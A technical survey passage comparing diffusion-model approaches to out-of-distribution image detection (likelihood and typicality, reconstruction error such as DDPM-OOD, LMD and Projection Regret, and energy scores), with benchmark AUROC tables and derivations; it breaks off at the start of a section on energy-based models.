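# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with diffusion models: reconstruction, energy, trajectory and score-geometry methods compared

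## The detection task and what a diffusion model makes measurable

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same probability distribution as a set of reference data. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID); all others are OOD. The task matters because a neural network returns an answer, often a confident one, for any input of the right shape, even one unlike its training data. For example, a skin lesion classifier will assign a lesion type to a photograph of a carpet. An OOD detector can reject such inputs before they reach the classifier.

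In the unsupervised form of the task, the designer has only unlabeled ID examples and no OOD examples, so they cannot train a classifier to tell the two apart. Instead, they compute a number for each input, called the OOD score, and compare it with the scores of the reference data.

Diffusion models, neural networks that learn to remove noise from data, are one source of such numbers. They are best known for generating images by starting from pure noise and denoising step by step. Detection uses the network's response to a given input at a given noise level rather than generated images, because a few short formulas relate that response to the training distribution.

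### Benchmarks and AUROC

Most published comparisons take two image datasets, call one ID and the other OOD, and measure how well a score separates them. The usual datasets are these:

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size and style in a hundred finer classes.
- SVHN: cropped street-view photographs of house numbers.
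- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.
- Textures: close-ups of surfaces and patterns, nearly always on the OOD side.
- ImageNet: a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, which often serves to train the diffusion model.

The order of a pair matters, so this report always names the ID set first, as in "CIFAR-10 against SVHN". The first four datasets give twelve ordered pairs, which form the main benchmark in *DUO* (2026), a diffusion-based detector. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is the standard near-OOD pair because the two datasets share much of their content and low-level statistics. CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a far-OOD pair because people can easily tell animals and vehicles from house numbers.

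The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals a probability:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big),$$

where $S$ is the OOD score, both inputs are random draws, and ties count half. Chance is 0.5. Below 0.5 the score still separates the sets, but in the wrong direction. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for papers, and for the same reason it does not tell an engineer where to put one.

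These pairs are hard for only some kinds of method. A simple covariance-scaled distance on the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, averages 0.990 over nine of the pairs in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### What the network learns

Let $x$ be a clean input with $d$ numbers in it ($d = 3072$ for a 32×32 colour image), and let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with unit variance in each coordinate. The forward process adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

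$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

When $x$ comes from the training data, $x_\sigma$ has density $p_\sigma$, which is the data density blurred by a Gaussian of width $\sigma$.

Many papers use a numbered timestep $t$ and shrink the image as the noise grows: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, with $\bar\alpha_t$ falling from 1 to nearly 0. Dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ recovers the form above with $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. The noise level can also be given as the log signal-to-noise ratio, which is $-2\log\sigma$ for data of unit scale.

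Training shows the network a noised input together with its noise level and asks for the noise. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon(x_\sigma, \sigma)\|^2 .$$

No network can recover $\varepsilon$ exactly, because many pairs of clean image and noise add up to the same $x_\sigma$. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average noise over those pairs, $\hat\varepsilon(x_\sigma,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_\sigma]$. Subtracting the predicted noise gives the denoiser's estimate of the clean input, $D(x_\sigma,\sigma) = x_\sigma - \sigma\hat\varepsilon(x_\sigma,\sigma)$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_\sigma]$ when the noise prediction is optimal.

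The link to probability is Tweedie's formula, which Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, take as their starting point:

$$D(x_\sigma,\sigma) = x_\sigma + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x_\sigma).$$

The gradient on the right is the score function. It points in the direction in which the blurred density rises fastest. The proof takes one line. The density $p_\sigma(y)$ is an average of Gaussians centred on clean images; differentiating each Gaussian brings down a factor $(x-y)/\sigma^2$, and dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the average into $(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y)/\sigma^2$. So the predicted noise, the denoised image and the score function are one piece of information in three forms:

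$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{x_\sigma - D}{\sigma} = -\sigma\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x_\sigma).$$

One more object completes the kit. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced the probability-flow ODE, a deterministic equation that moves an input between data and noise. Random noising and this equation produce the same density $p_\sigma$ at every noise level. In the form that *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives, and with $\sigma$ itself as the clock, it reads

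$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = -\sigma\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x) = \hat\varepsilon(x,\sigma).$$

The predicted noise is thus the velocity along the path. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, build a detector on the same equation in the rescaled timestep coordinates. Their printed formula for the time variable has a stray square on $\bar\alpha_t$; the $\sigma$ above is consistent with their rescaling.

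### ID-trained and source-trained models

Two set-ups share these formulas, and comparison tables often mix them. In the ID-trained setting, the diffusion model is trained on the ID data, and $p_\sigma$ is the blurred ID density. In the source-trained setting, one frozen model trained on a source dataset is used for every detection task, and the reference data enter only through their scores. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) call the source a foundation dataset in *SCOPED*, and Rouzoumka and colleagues call this setting the cross-backbone case.

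A frozen model is appealing in practice because it needs only a pass over some reference images. *Geometry over Density* (2026) estimates that traditional detectors need 50,000 to 200,000 ID images and a new training run for each domain.

The detection score has a different meaning when the model is trained on neither of the datasets being compared. For a model trained on CelebA faces, a CIFAR-10 frog and an SVHN house number are both unlike the training data, and neither is near the region where training constrained the network. Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore expect the learned score function to be accurate only near the high-density regions of the source dataset. A detector trained on the source works if the two sets of images differ from it in ways that give them different detection scores, but the theory doesn't predict which set will score higher.

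Heng and colleagues tested how much the source dataset matters by running one detector with several frozen models over twelve pairs. The average AUROC was 0.931 with CelebA as source, 0.853 with CIFAR-10, 0.850 with ImageNet and 0.838 with SVHN. With random weights it was 0.501, so the model does need to be trained on something. CelebA's lead comes mainly from the pairs that contain CelebA. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, for example, the CelebA model reached 0.897 and the ImageNet model 0.502. In a third of the pairs CelebA was the ID set, so the CelebA model had been trained on ID data.

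### Likelihood, and how it fails

With an ID-trained model the obvious OOD score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), $-\log p(x)$. Inputs that are improbable under the model should be the foreign ones. Diffusion models can supply this number. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains how: follow the probability-flow ODE from the input out to pure noise, where the density is a known Gaussian, and keep account of how the flow stretches volume on the way. In the present notation,

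$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\sigma_{\max}}\!\big(x(\sigma_{\max})\big) + \int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} \operatorname{tr}\frac{\partial\hat\varepsilon}{\partial x}\big(x(\sigma),\sigma\big)\,d\sigma .$$

A common substitute is the variational bound on the likelihood, a weighted sum of denoising errors over all noise levels.

Likelihood was known to be unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs before diffusion detectors existed. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, an invertible network with an exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10. They measured negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while SVHN images, which show house numbers, averaged 2.389. Over 3072 dimensions that gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical SVHN image had a density some $2^{3300}$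 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Constant-colour images scored even lower, at 0.589. Averaging five models did not remove the effect, and it also appeared in PixelCNN and variational autoencoders. It occurred in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Diffusion models can also assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. Heng and colleagues computed the variational bound with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN, a figure that Barkley and colleagues reproduce in their own table. This means that a random SVHN image is rated less probable than a random CIFAR-10 image only about one time in eleven. If both score distributions were Gaussian with equal spread, the SVHN mean would be about 1.9 standard deviations from the CIFAR-10 mean, in the direction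 of higher estimated likelihood.

| ID against OOD | AUROC of diffusion NLL |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.091 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.521 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.814 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.990 |

Flipping the sign of the score would turn 0.091 into 0.909, but it would also turn the 0.990 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 into 0.010. Neither sign works for all pairs, and someone without OOD examples cannot know which to pick.

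The 2018 paper's explanation starts from a second-order expansion of the log-density around a shared mean. The expected difference in log-likelihood between a foreign distribution $q$ and the training distribution $p^*$ is roughly

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla^2\log p\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big),$$

where the $\Sigma$ are covariances. Where the log-density curves downwards, data with the same mean and smaller variance score higher. SVHN fits the description: its three colour channels have variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the phrase of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

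Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this account by adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN. The pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet the noisy SVHN images dropped below CIFAR-10 in likelihood. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the shift fits a standard deviation of that size.) They conclude that variance cannot explain the anomaly. This is right for per-pixel variance, but the full covariance could still explain it. Natural images vary very little in fine, high-frequency directions, so a good density model is steeply curved there, and a trace of noise in thousands of such directions can lower the likelihood more than SVHN's low variance in coarse directions raises it. The experiment also suggests that much of SVHN's advantage comes from being smooth.

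Simplicity tracks likelihood closely. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several networks. The ranking from a diffusion model had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++, which has a quite different architecture, and 0.76 with how well each image compresses as a JPEG. They then retrained Glow on a single image, the most complex one in the training set by Glow's own estimate, and the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original. The same test on PixelCNN++ gave only 0.13, so the result does not hold for every model. But a density estimate that hardly changes when nearly all of the training data are removed cannot give a detector much information about those data. The cause is still unresolved.

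Other papers also link high likelihood to a loss of detail. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) steered generation towards high density and got cartoon-like or blurry pictures. In brain recordings, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the more a perturbation smoothed the signal, the more its likelihood rose. The failure depends on which datasets are paired. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) used the loss of a large ImageNet diffusion model as the score and reports a very poor result on Textures but a decent one on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) argues that likelihood recovers much of its value when it is computed on a trained encoder's features instead of pixels.

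### Typicality

Part of the puzzle is explained by the difference between density and probability, which is large in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian in $d = 3072$ dimensions has its highest density at the origin. But the squared length of a random draw is a sum of 3072 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so nearly every draw has length close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Samples therefore lie in a thin shell and almost none fall near the origin, because there is so much more volume around radius 55 than near the centre that it outweighs the lower density there.

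In terms of log-density,

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac d2\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\|x\|^2 .$$

For random draws, the last term averages $d/2 = 1536$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 39$. At the origin the term is zero, about 39 standard deviations below that average, so random draws almost never land near it. A detector that rejects only low densities would still accept the origin and rank it as the best ID input.

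Information theory has a name for the shell. The typical set contains the points whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average, the entropy $H$. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of $M$ inputs the statistic is

$$\Big|\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\,\Big| ,$$

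with $H$ estimated as the mean NLL of the training set. To set the threshold, they resample batches of the same size from held-out ID data and take a high quantile of the results.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on CelebA, the test could not detect the CIFAR sets because their likelihoods peaked at almost the same value as those of the CelebA faces. A detector needs to work on single images ($M = 1$), and for that case Heng and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.870 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.634 for CelebA against CIFAR-10, again with Glow.

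Testing whether an input has typical density works less well than the Gaussian picture suggests, for two reasons. First, the log-likelihoods of real images vary widely instead of concentrating in a thin shell. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes this spread for ImageNet, from sparse, simple scenes at one end to dense textures at the other, and an out-of-distribution image can easily fall within it. Second, even under an exact Gaussian, a vector with 55.4 in one coordinate and zero in all the others has typical density, yet a sample like it would almost never be drawn. *StressDream* (2026) explains that a typical sample has many statistics near their expected values, and likelihood is only one of them. The diffusion-based scores can be read as attempts to find other such statistics that better separate out-of-distribution inputs.

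### From a score to a decision

Given a score $S(x)$, the simplest detection rule is a one-sided test that flags an input if $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be set using ID data alone. For example, setting it at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out ID inputs gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test is sound when theory or experience guarantees that OOD inputs score high. Likelihood and several diffusion scores lack this guarantee, and the solvable examples later include numerical cases in which OOD inputs score lower than ID inputs.

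A two-sided test flags scores that are unusually high or unusually low. Barkley and colleagues use a smoother version of the idea, as do Heng and colleagues for their one-dimensional score. They compute the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of the ID reference inputs and put a small Gaussian bump $\varphi$ of width $b$ on each. The average is a kernel density estimate (KDE) of how ID scores are distributed:

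$$h(s) = \frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi\!\Big(\frac{s-s_i}{b}\Big), \qquad \text{calibrated OOD score} = -\log h\big(S(x)\big).$$

An input now gets a high value whenever its raw score is rare among ID inputs, whether that score is unusually low, unusually high, or in a gap between two clusters. When the score is a short list of numbers, a Gaussian mixture can replace the KDE. The density model covers only one or a few dimensions, where density estimation is easy, so it avoids the problems of likelihood over 3072 pixel values.

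Source-trained detection depends on this calibration, because a raw score from a model trained on other data has no natural zero or direction. If OOD inputs always score high, however, a two-sided rule uses part of its false-alarm allowance on the low tail, where there are no OOD inputs to detect. Calibration also helps only if the score separates in-distribution from OOD inputs. For example, *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that diffusion log-likelihood with thresholds on both sides reaches 0.945 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, but that the best variant of this baseline reaches only 0.560 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

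## Reconstruction error after noising and denoising

A reconstruction method corrupts an input, restores it with a model, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained only on faces should restore a face well but turn a house number into something else. Before diffusion models, researchers tried this with autoencoders, networks that compress an input through a narrow hidden layer and then expand it again. The width of that layer had to be set before training, and it was hard to choose because a layer that is too narrow reconstructs even in-distribution inputs badly, while one that is too wide lets the network copy any input. In a diffusion model, the amount of added noise plays the same role as the width, but the user can change it without retraining.

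### DDPM-OOD step by step

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, built the standard detector of this kind, DDPM-OOD. (DDPM stands for denoising diffusion probabilistic model.) It uses an ID-trained model and scores an input $x$ as follows:

1. Add noise to $x$ at $N$ different levels. The original experiment used $N = 100$, evenly spaced over 1000 timesteps.
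2. Run the reverse process from each noised copy down to zero noise. This gives $N$ reconstructions $\hat x_t$.
3. Measure the distance from $x$ to each reconstruction in two ways. One is the mean squared error (MSE) over pixels. The other is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two images.
4. Standardise each distance with the mean $\mu_{t,k}$ and standard deviation $s_{t,k}$ of held-out ID images at the same noise level $t$ and under the same measure $k$.
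5. Average the $2N$ results:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{t}\sum_{k\in\{\text{MSE},\,\text{LPIPS}\}} \frac{d_k(x,\hat x_t)-\mu_{t,k}}{s_{t,k}} .$$

Step 2 runs the full reverse process, which produces one sharp image. Applying the denoiser $D$ once would instead return the average of all clean images compatible with the noised copy, and that average is blurry at high noise.

Step 4 is needed because errors grow with the noise level, so the raw distances from the noisiest copies would otherwise dominate the score. Step 5 makes the test one-sided, since only large errors count as evidence that an input is OOD. Graham and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine to the list of standardised distances, so that any unusual pattern would raise the score. Both did worse than the plain average. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, for example, the AUROC was 0.685 for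 the average, 0.558 for the mixture and 0.568 for the support vector machine. Graham and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noisy signals. The average also builds in the assumption that OOD errors are larger, which helps whenever it is true.

### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Gaussian data show what the noise removes. Suppose the ID data have variance $\lambda$ along some direction in pixel space. After noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noised input still carries

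$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\Big)\ \text{bits}$$

about the original position along that direction, and the best denoiser keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of the observed deviation from the mean. With $\sigma = 1$, a coarse direction with $\lambda = 100$ keeps 99% and 3.3 bits. A fine direction with $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps 1% and 0.007 bits. Increasing the noise therefore erases an image from fine detail up to overall layout, and the model fills in whatever is missing from what it learned about ID data.

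Reconstruction error can reveal an OOD input only if the noise erases the features that make it different but leaves enough of the image for ID inputs to be reconstructed closely. A wide range of noise levels met both conditions for the model that Graham and colleagues trained on SVHN. Reconstructions of house numbers still resembled the originals after noising to timestep 500 or 600, while reconstructions of images from other datasets began to look different from the originals after timestep 100 and bore almost no resemblance to them by 400. Above about timestep 700, the outputs were close to fresh samples regardless of the input.

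The useful range of noise levels depends on the type of shift. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, 2023) applied the method to brain MRI and abdominal CT scans with artificial defects. At timesteps 10 and 50 the reconstructions reproduced the defects, and at 500 and 800 they distorted everything, so the paper used timestep 200. At that level the detector caught blurred scans and scans with uneven brightness, but it did poorly on elastic deformations, swapped patches and blacked-out slices. A deformed brain has normal tissue texture almost everywhere, and its abnormal outline is coarse enough to remain visible after noising.

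Using many noise levels avoids having to choose one, and Graham and colleagues found that discarding the nearly uninformative high levels did not improve the average result. But their comparison with a single-level method overstates the benefit of using many levels. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD scored 0.979, while the single-level baseline, at timestep 250, scored 0.378. The baseline used only MSE, and DDPM-OOD with all 100 levels scored 0.402 when restricted to MSE, so almost all of the gain on this pair came from the perceptual distance.

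### The original results

The 2022 experiments covered fifteen pairs of ID and OOD datasets, including flipped copies of each ID dataset as OOD data. DDPM-OOD had the best average rank, 1.9, and beat the runner-up, density-of-states estimation (rank 3.5), on thirteen pairs. Density-of-states estimation checks whether several statistics of a Glow model are jointly typical. Some of the clearest gains were on flipped images, such as upside-down FashionMNIST clothing, where the AUROC rose from 0.671 to 0.886. The AUROC was 0.505 on mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs, but these are arguably still ID. On six classes of small medical images, with each class in turn as ID, the lowest AUROC was 0.993. Later papers that re-ran DDPM-OOD report different values for some of the same pairs.

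The ablation by distance measure contains the most useful numbers:

| ID against OOD | MSE only | LPIPS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |

Each measure performs at chance or worse on at least one dataset pair. Pixel error works well when the in-distribution data are simpler than the out-of-distribution data, and badly when they are more complex.

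### Masking instead of noise

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMD ("lift, map, detect"), which deletes parts of the image and leaves the rest intact, whereas noising damages the whole image a little. LMD lays an 8×8 checkerboard over the image and deletes half the squares. The reverse process then starts from pure noise. After every denoising step, LMD overwrites the undeleted squares with a copy of the original noised to the current level, so the model has to fill the gaps to match the real surroundings. The next attempt swaps the deleted and kept squares, so two attempts cover the whole image. The score is the median LPIPS distance over ten attempts, which limits the influence of an unusually poor fill.

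LMD averaged 0.907 over twelve dataset pairs of small photographs and handwritten or clothing images. Likelihood corrected for image complexity averaged 0.833, and a distance on pretrained features averaged 0.821. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, LMD scored 0.992 when SVHN was the OOD set but only 0.607 when CIFAR-100 was, where the pretrained-feature distance scored 0.806. With SVHN as the ID set, LMD scored lower than plain likelihood (0.914 against 0.974 when CIFAR-10 was the OOD set).

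Masking contributed little on the photographs. When Liu and colleagues replaced masking with noising to timestep 500 and kept everything else the same, the two CIFAR-10 results were 0.976 and 0.600. The choice of distance mattered far more, as it did for DDPM-OOD. Switching to MSE lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.992 to 0.155.

### Subtracting a second reconstruction

Reconstruction error fails on near-OOD pairs for a different reason, according to *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Most of the distance between an image and its reconstruction comes from the background, which changes a little for every input. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on churches redraws a bridge as a church, but the altered region is so small that the bridge gets a lower score than ordinary churches.

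Their remedy is to estimate the background's share and subtract it. Write $\Pi_t(x)$ for the result of noising $x$ to level $t$ and mapping it back to a clean image. If $x$ is a bridge, $x' = \Pi_\alpha(x)$ is a church with nearly the same background. Reconstructing $x'$ again should disturb the background about as much as before while leaving the church a church. The score is therefore

$$S_{PR}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,d\big(x,\Pi_\beta(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\,d\big(x',\Pi_\beta(x')\big),$$

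where $d$ is LPIPS and the averages run over the noise. A consistency model, a network trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one in a single pass, makes the many reconstructions affordable.

With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the first term alone gave 0.667. Subtracting the second term raised this to 0.760, and summing over several pairs of noise levels raised it to 0.775, compared with 0.620 for LMD using the same consistency model. With the datasets reversed, the result was 0.577, hardly better than LMD's 0.573. The correction assumes that the first reconstruction turns an OOD object into an ID one. When the training data covers a hundred varied classes, many OOD objects may need little change to look ID, which would explain the weak result.

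Replacing the consistency model with a full diffusion sampler, which generates better images, barely improved the result (0.763 against 0.761 under matched settings). Choi and colleagues chose the noise levels without OOD data by using rotated ID images as stand-ins and searching for levels at which the method detected them.

### One-step residuals and deterministic reconstruction

The cheapest reconstruction applies the denoiser once. Since $x = x_\sigma - \sigma\varepsilon$ and $D = x_\sigma - \sigma\hat\varepsilon$, the residual is

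$$x - D(x_\sigma,\sigma) = \sigma(\hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon),$$

which is the training error scaled by the noise level. The variational bound on the likelihood is built from the same errors, so one-step pixel residuals can share the failures of the NLL score.

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, compared one-step residuals with a new method, ODEED, on satellite images of Germany and Louisiana. They trained the models only on images taken before a flood. ODEED integrates the probability-flow ODE from the clean image to a chosen noise level and back, then measures the distance between the original and reconstructed images. It adds no random noise, so the score does not vary between runs.

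| ID against OOD | One-step, MSE | One-step, LPIPS | ODEED, MSE | ODEED, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before against after the flood, Germany | 0.288 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 |
| Before against after the flood, Louisiana | 0.422 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 |
| No visible flood against flood, Germany | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 |
| No visible flood against flood, Louisiana | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 |
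| Germany against Louisiana | 0.863 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 |
| Louisiana against Germany | 0.335 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 |

ODEED was best on all four flood tasks but poor at telling the regions apart. The best noise level depended on the task and the distance metric. With MSE, low noise worked best for visible floods and medium noise for the before-and-after task. With LPIPS, the reverse was true. Le Bellier and Audebert tuned the noise level on validation data, so someone without flood images would have to guess it.

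It is less clear why ODEED works. Integrating an ODE forwards and then backwards returns every starting point exactly, whether ID or OOD, provided the learned velocity is smooth and the solver is accurate. The distance ODEED measures therefore comes from solver error. The experiments used 20 solver steps, or five at low noise. Errors build up where the path bends between steps. On this reading, ODEED indirectly measures the path's shape, and a more accurate solver would weaken its signal.

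### Why foreign inputs can reconstruct well

Pixel error was lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 in two studies, and lower for post-flood images than for pre-flood ones in both regions. The last two rows of the satellite table are also asymmetric. One-step MSE gives 0.863 in one direction and 0.335 in the other, as would happen if Louisiana images were harder to denoise than German ones regardless of which region the model was trained on.

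*DUO* gives an exact account for an optimal denoiser. Let $p$ be the ID distribution, $q$ the OOD distribution, and $D_p$ and $D_q$ the best denoisers for each. $D_q$ is the mean of the clean OOD images compatible with a noisy input, so the error of $D_p$ on OOD data splits into two parts, as in Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_p\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_q\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_q\|D_q-D_p\|^2 .$$

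Subtracting the ID error gives the gap that a detector relies on:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x-D_q\|^2-\mathbb{E}_p\|x-D_p\|^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q-D_p\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}\,\ge\,0}.$$

Reconstruction scores are meant to detect the mismatch term. The difficulty term compares how hard the two datasets are to denoise, using a denoiser specialized for each, and does not measure whether an input is out of distribution. If the OOD data are easy enough to denoise, the difficulty term outweighs the mismatch term and OOD inputs get the lower error.

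The *DUO* experiments added a denoiser trained on SVHN, purely as a diagnostic, to estimate how large the terms are in practice. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN has from being easier to denoise. The estimated terms summed to within 8.3% of the observed gap, so the account also holds well for trained networks.

Two small examples from the same paper show different forms of the failure. In the first, both distributions are Gaussian with mean zero. Along a direction where the ID variance is $\lambda$ and the OOD variance is $\mu$, the gap is

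$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\Big)^{2}(\mu-\lambda).$$

Out-of-distribution data that vary less than in-distribution data in every direction have a lower average reconstruction error at every noise level, so combining errors across levels cannot help detect them.

In the second example, the ID data lie on two parallel sheets at $+m$ and $-m$, and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between. If $y$ is the noisy coordinate perpendicular to the sheets, the best guess of the clean coordinate is $m\tanh(my/\sigma^2)$. Under heavy noise this is close to zero, because the denoiser averages over the two sheets. An OOD point at zero comes back almost unchanged, while an ID point has a squared error of about $m^2$. Under light noise the denoiser moves each point to the nearer sheet, so OOD points correctly have the larger error. The two errors are equal at $\sigma \approx 0.95m$, so in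 this example the noise level determines which is larger.

Real images resemble the first example more closely. A denoiser lowers its loss mainly by learning that neighbouring pixels tend to match and that edges continue, which is true of nearly all photographs. A house number has a few flat areas and clean edges, so these rules restore most of it. Fur and foliage contain fine detail that no denoiser can recover once noise has covered it, even if it was trained on many animal images. Le Bellier and Audebert's satellite study supports this view, since swapping the German and Louisianan models changed the AUROC of one-step LPIPS residuals on the four flood tasks by at most 0.04.

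LPIPS corrects the order on SVHN by measuring errors with features from a second network trained to recognise objects, so part of the detection ability comes from that network rather than the diffusion model. Choi and colleagues tried to do without it by comparing internal features of the consistency model. This gave 0.917 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.734 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.993 and 0.775 for LPIPS. *DUO* keeps the pixel error but adds a second score taken from inside the denoiser.

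### Current use in offline reinforcement learning

One-step residuals remain in use where inputs are short lists of numbers and no perceptual distance exists. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system from a fixed log of past behaviour, without trying out actions itself. Its value estimates for actions missing from the log are often far too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND PENALIZATION*, detect such actions with DOSER, a method that trains one diffusion denoiser on the logged actions, conditioned on the state in which each was taken, and another on the states. DOSER adds a random level of noise to a proposed action, denoises it once, and flags the action if the reconstruction error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on logged actions.

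DOSER then gives a flagged action a bonus if a learned model of the system predicts that it leads to a familiar next state at least as valuable as the one reached by the best action similar to those in the logged data. Otherwise, training pushes the flagged action's value estimate towards the lowest possible value.

On nine simulated walking and running datasets, DOSER averaged a normalised score of 93.2, against 93.0 for the best earlier method. The version that penalises every flagged action averaged 91.6, so detection with a plain penalty accounts for most of the performance. In a direct test of detection on these tasks, the diffusion residual beat the reconstruction error of a conditional variational autoencoder on every dataset. The best percentile threshold was stricter for narrow datasets than for diverse ones.

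The risk in the two-sheet example applies here too. If the drivers in a dataset swerve left or right around an obstacle, driving straight ahead lies midway between these two actions, and at high noise its residual can be smaller than that of either swerve. DOSER draws its noise levels at random from the training range, so some may be high enough to cause this problem. Keeping the noise well below the distance between the two kinds of action would avoid it.

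## The energy of the predicted noise across noise levels

An energy score measures how large the network's noise prediction is, or how much the prediction changes from one noise level to the next. Unlike a reconstruction score, it doesn't compare a restored image with the original, so it needs no perceptual distance or reverse process, and about ten forward passes are enough.

The word "energy" has three meanings in this literature:

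- Path Energy is the sum of the squared noise predictions over several noise levels.
- Dynamics Energy is the sum of the squared differences between predictions at neighbouring noise levels.
- In an energy-based model, the energy $E(x)$ is a single number that a network outputs for an input. It defines a probability density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$.

Path Energy and Dynamics Energy depend on the slope of the log-density, since $\hat\varepsilon = -\sigma\nabla\log p_\sigma$, while $E(x)$ is a proxy for the log-density itself. They can therefore give different results. For example, at the top of a small, isolated bump in a low-density region, the slope is zero and the predicted noise is small, but $E$ is high.

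### Scalar energy from an energy-based model

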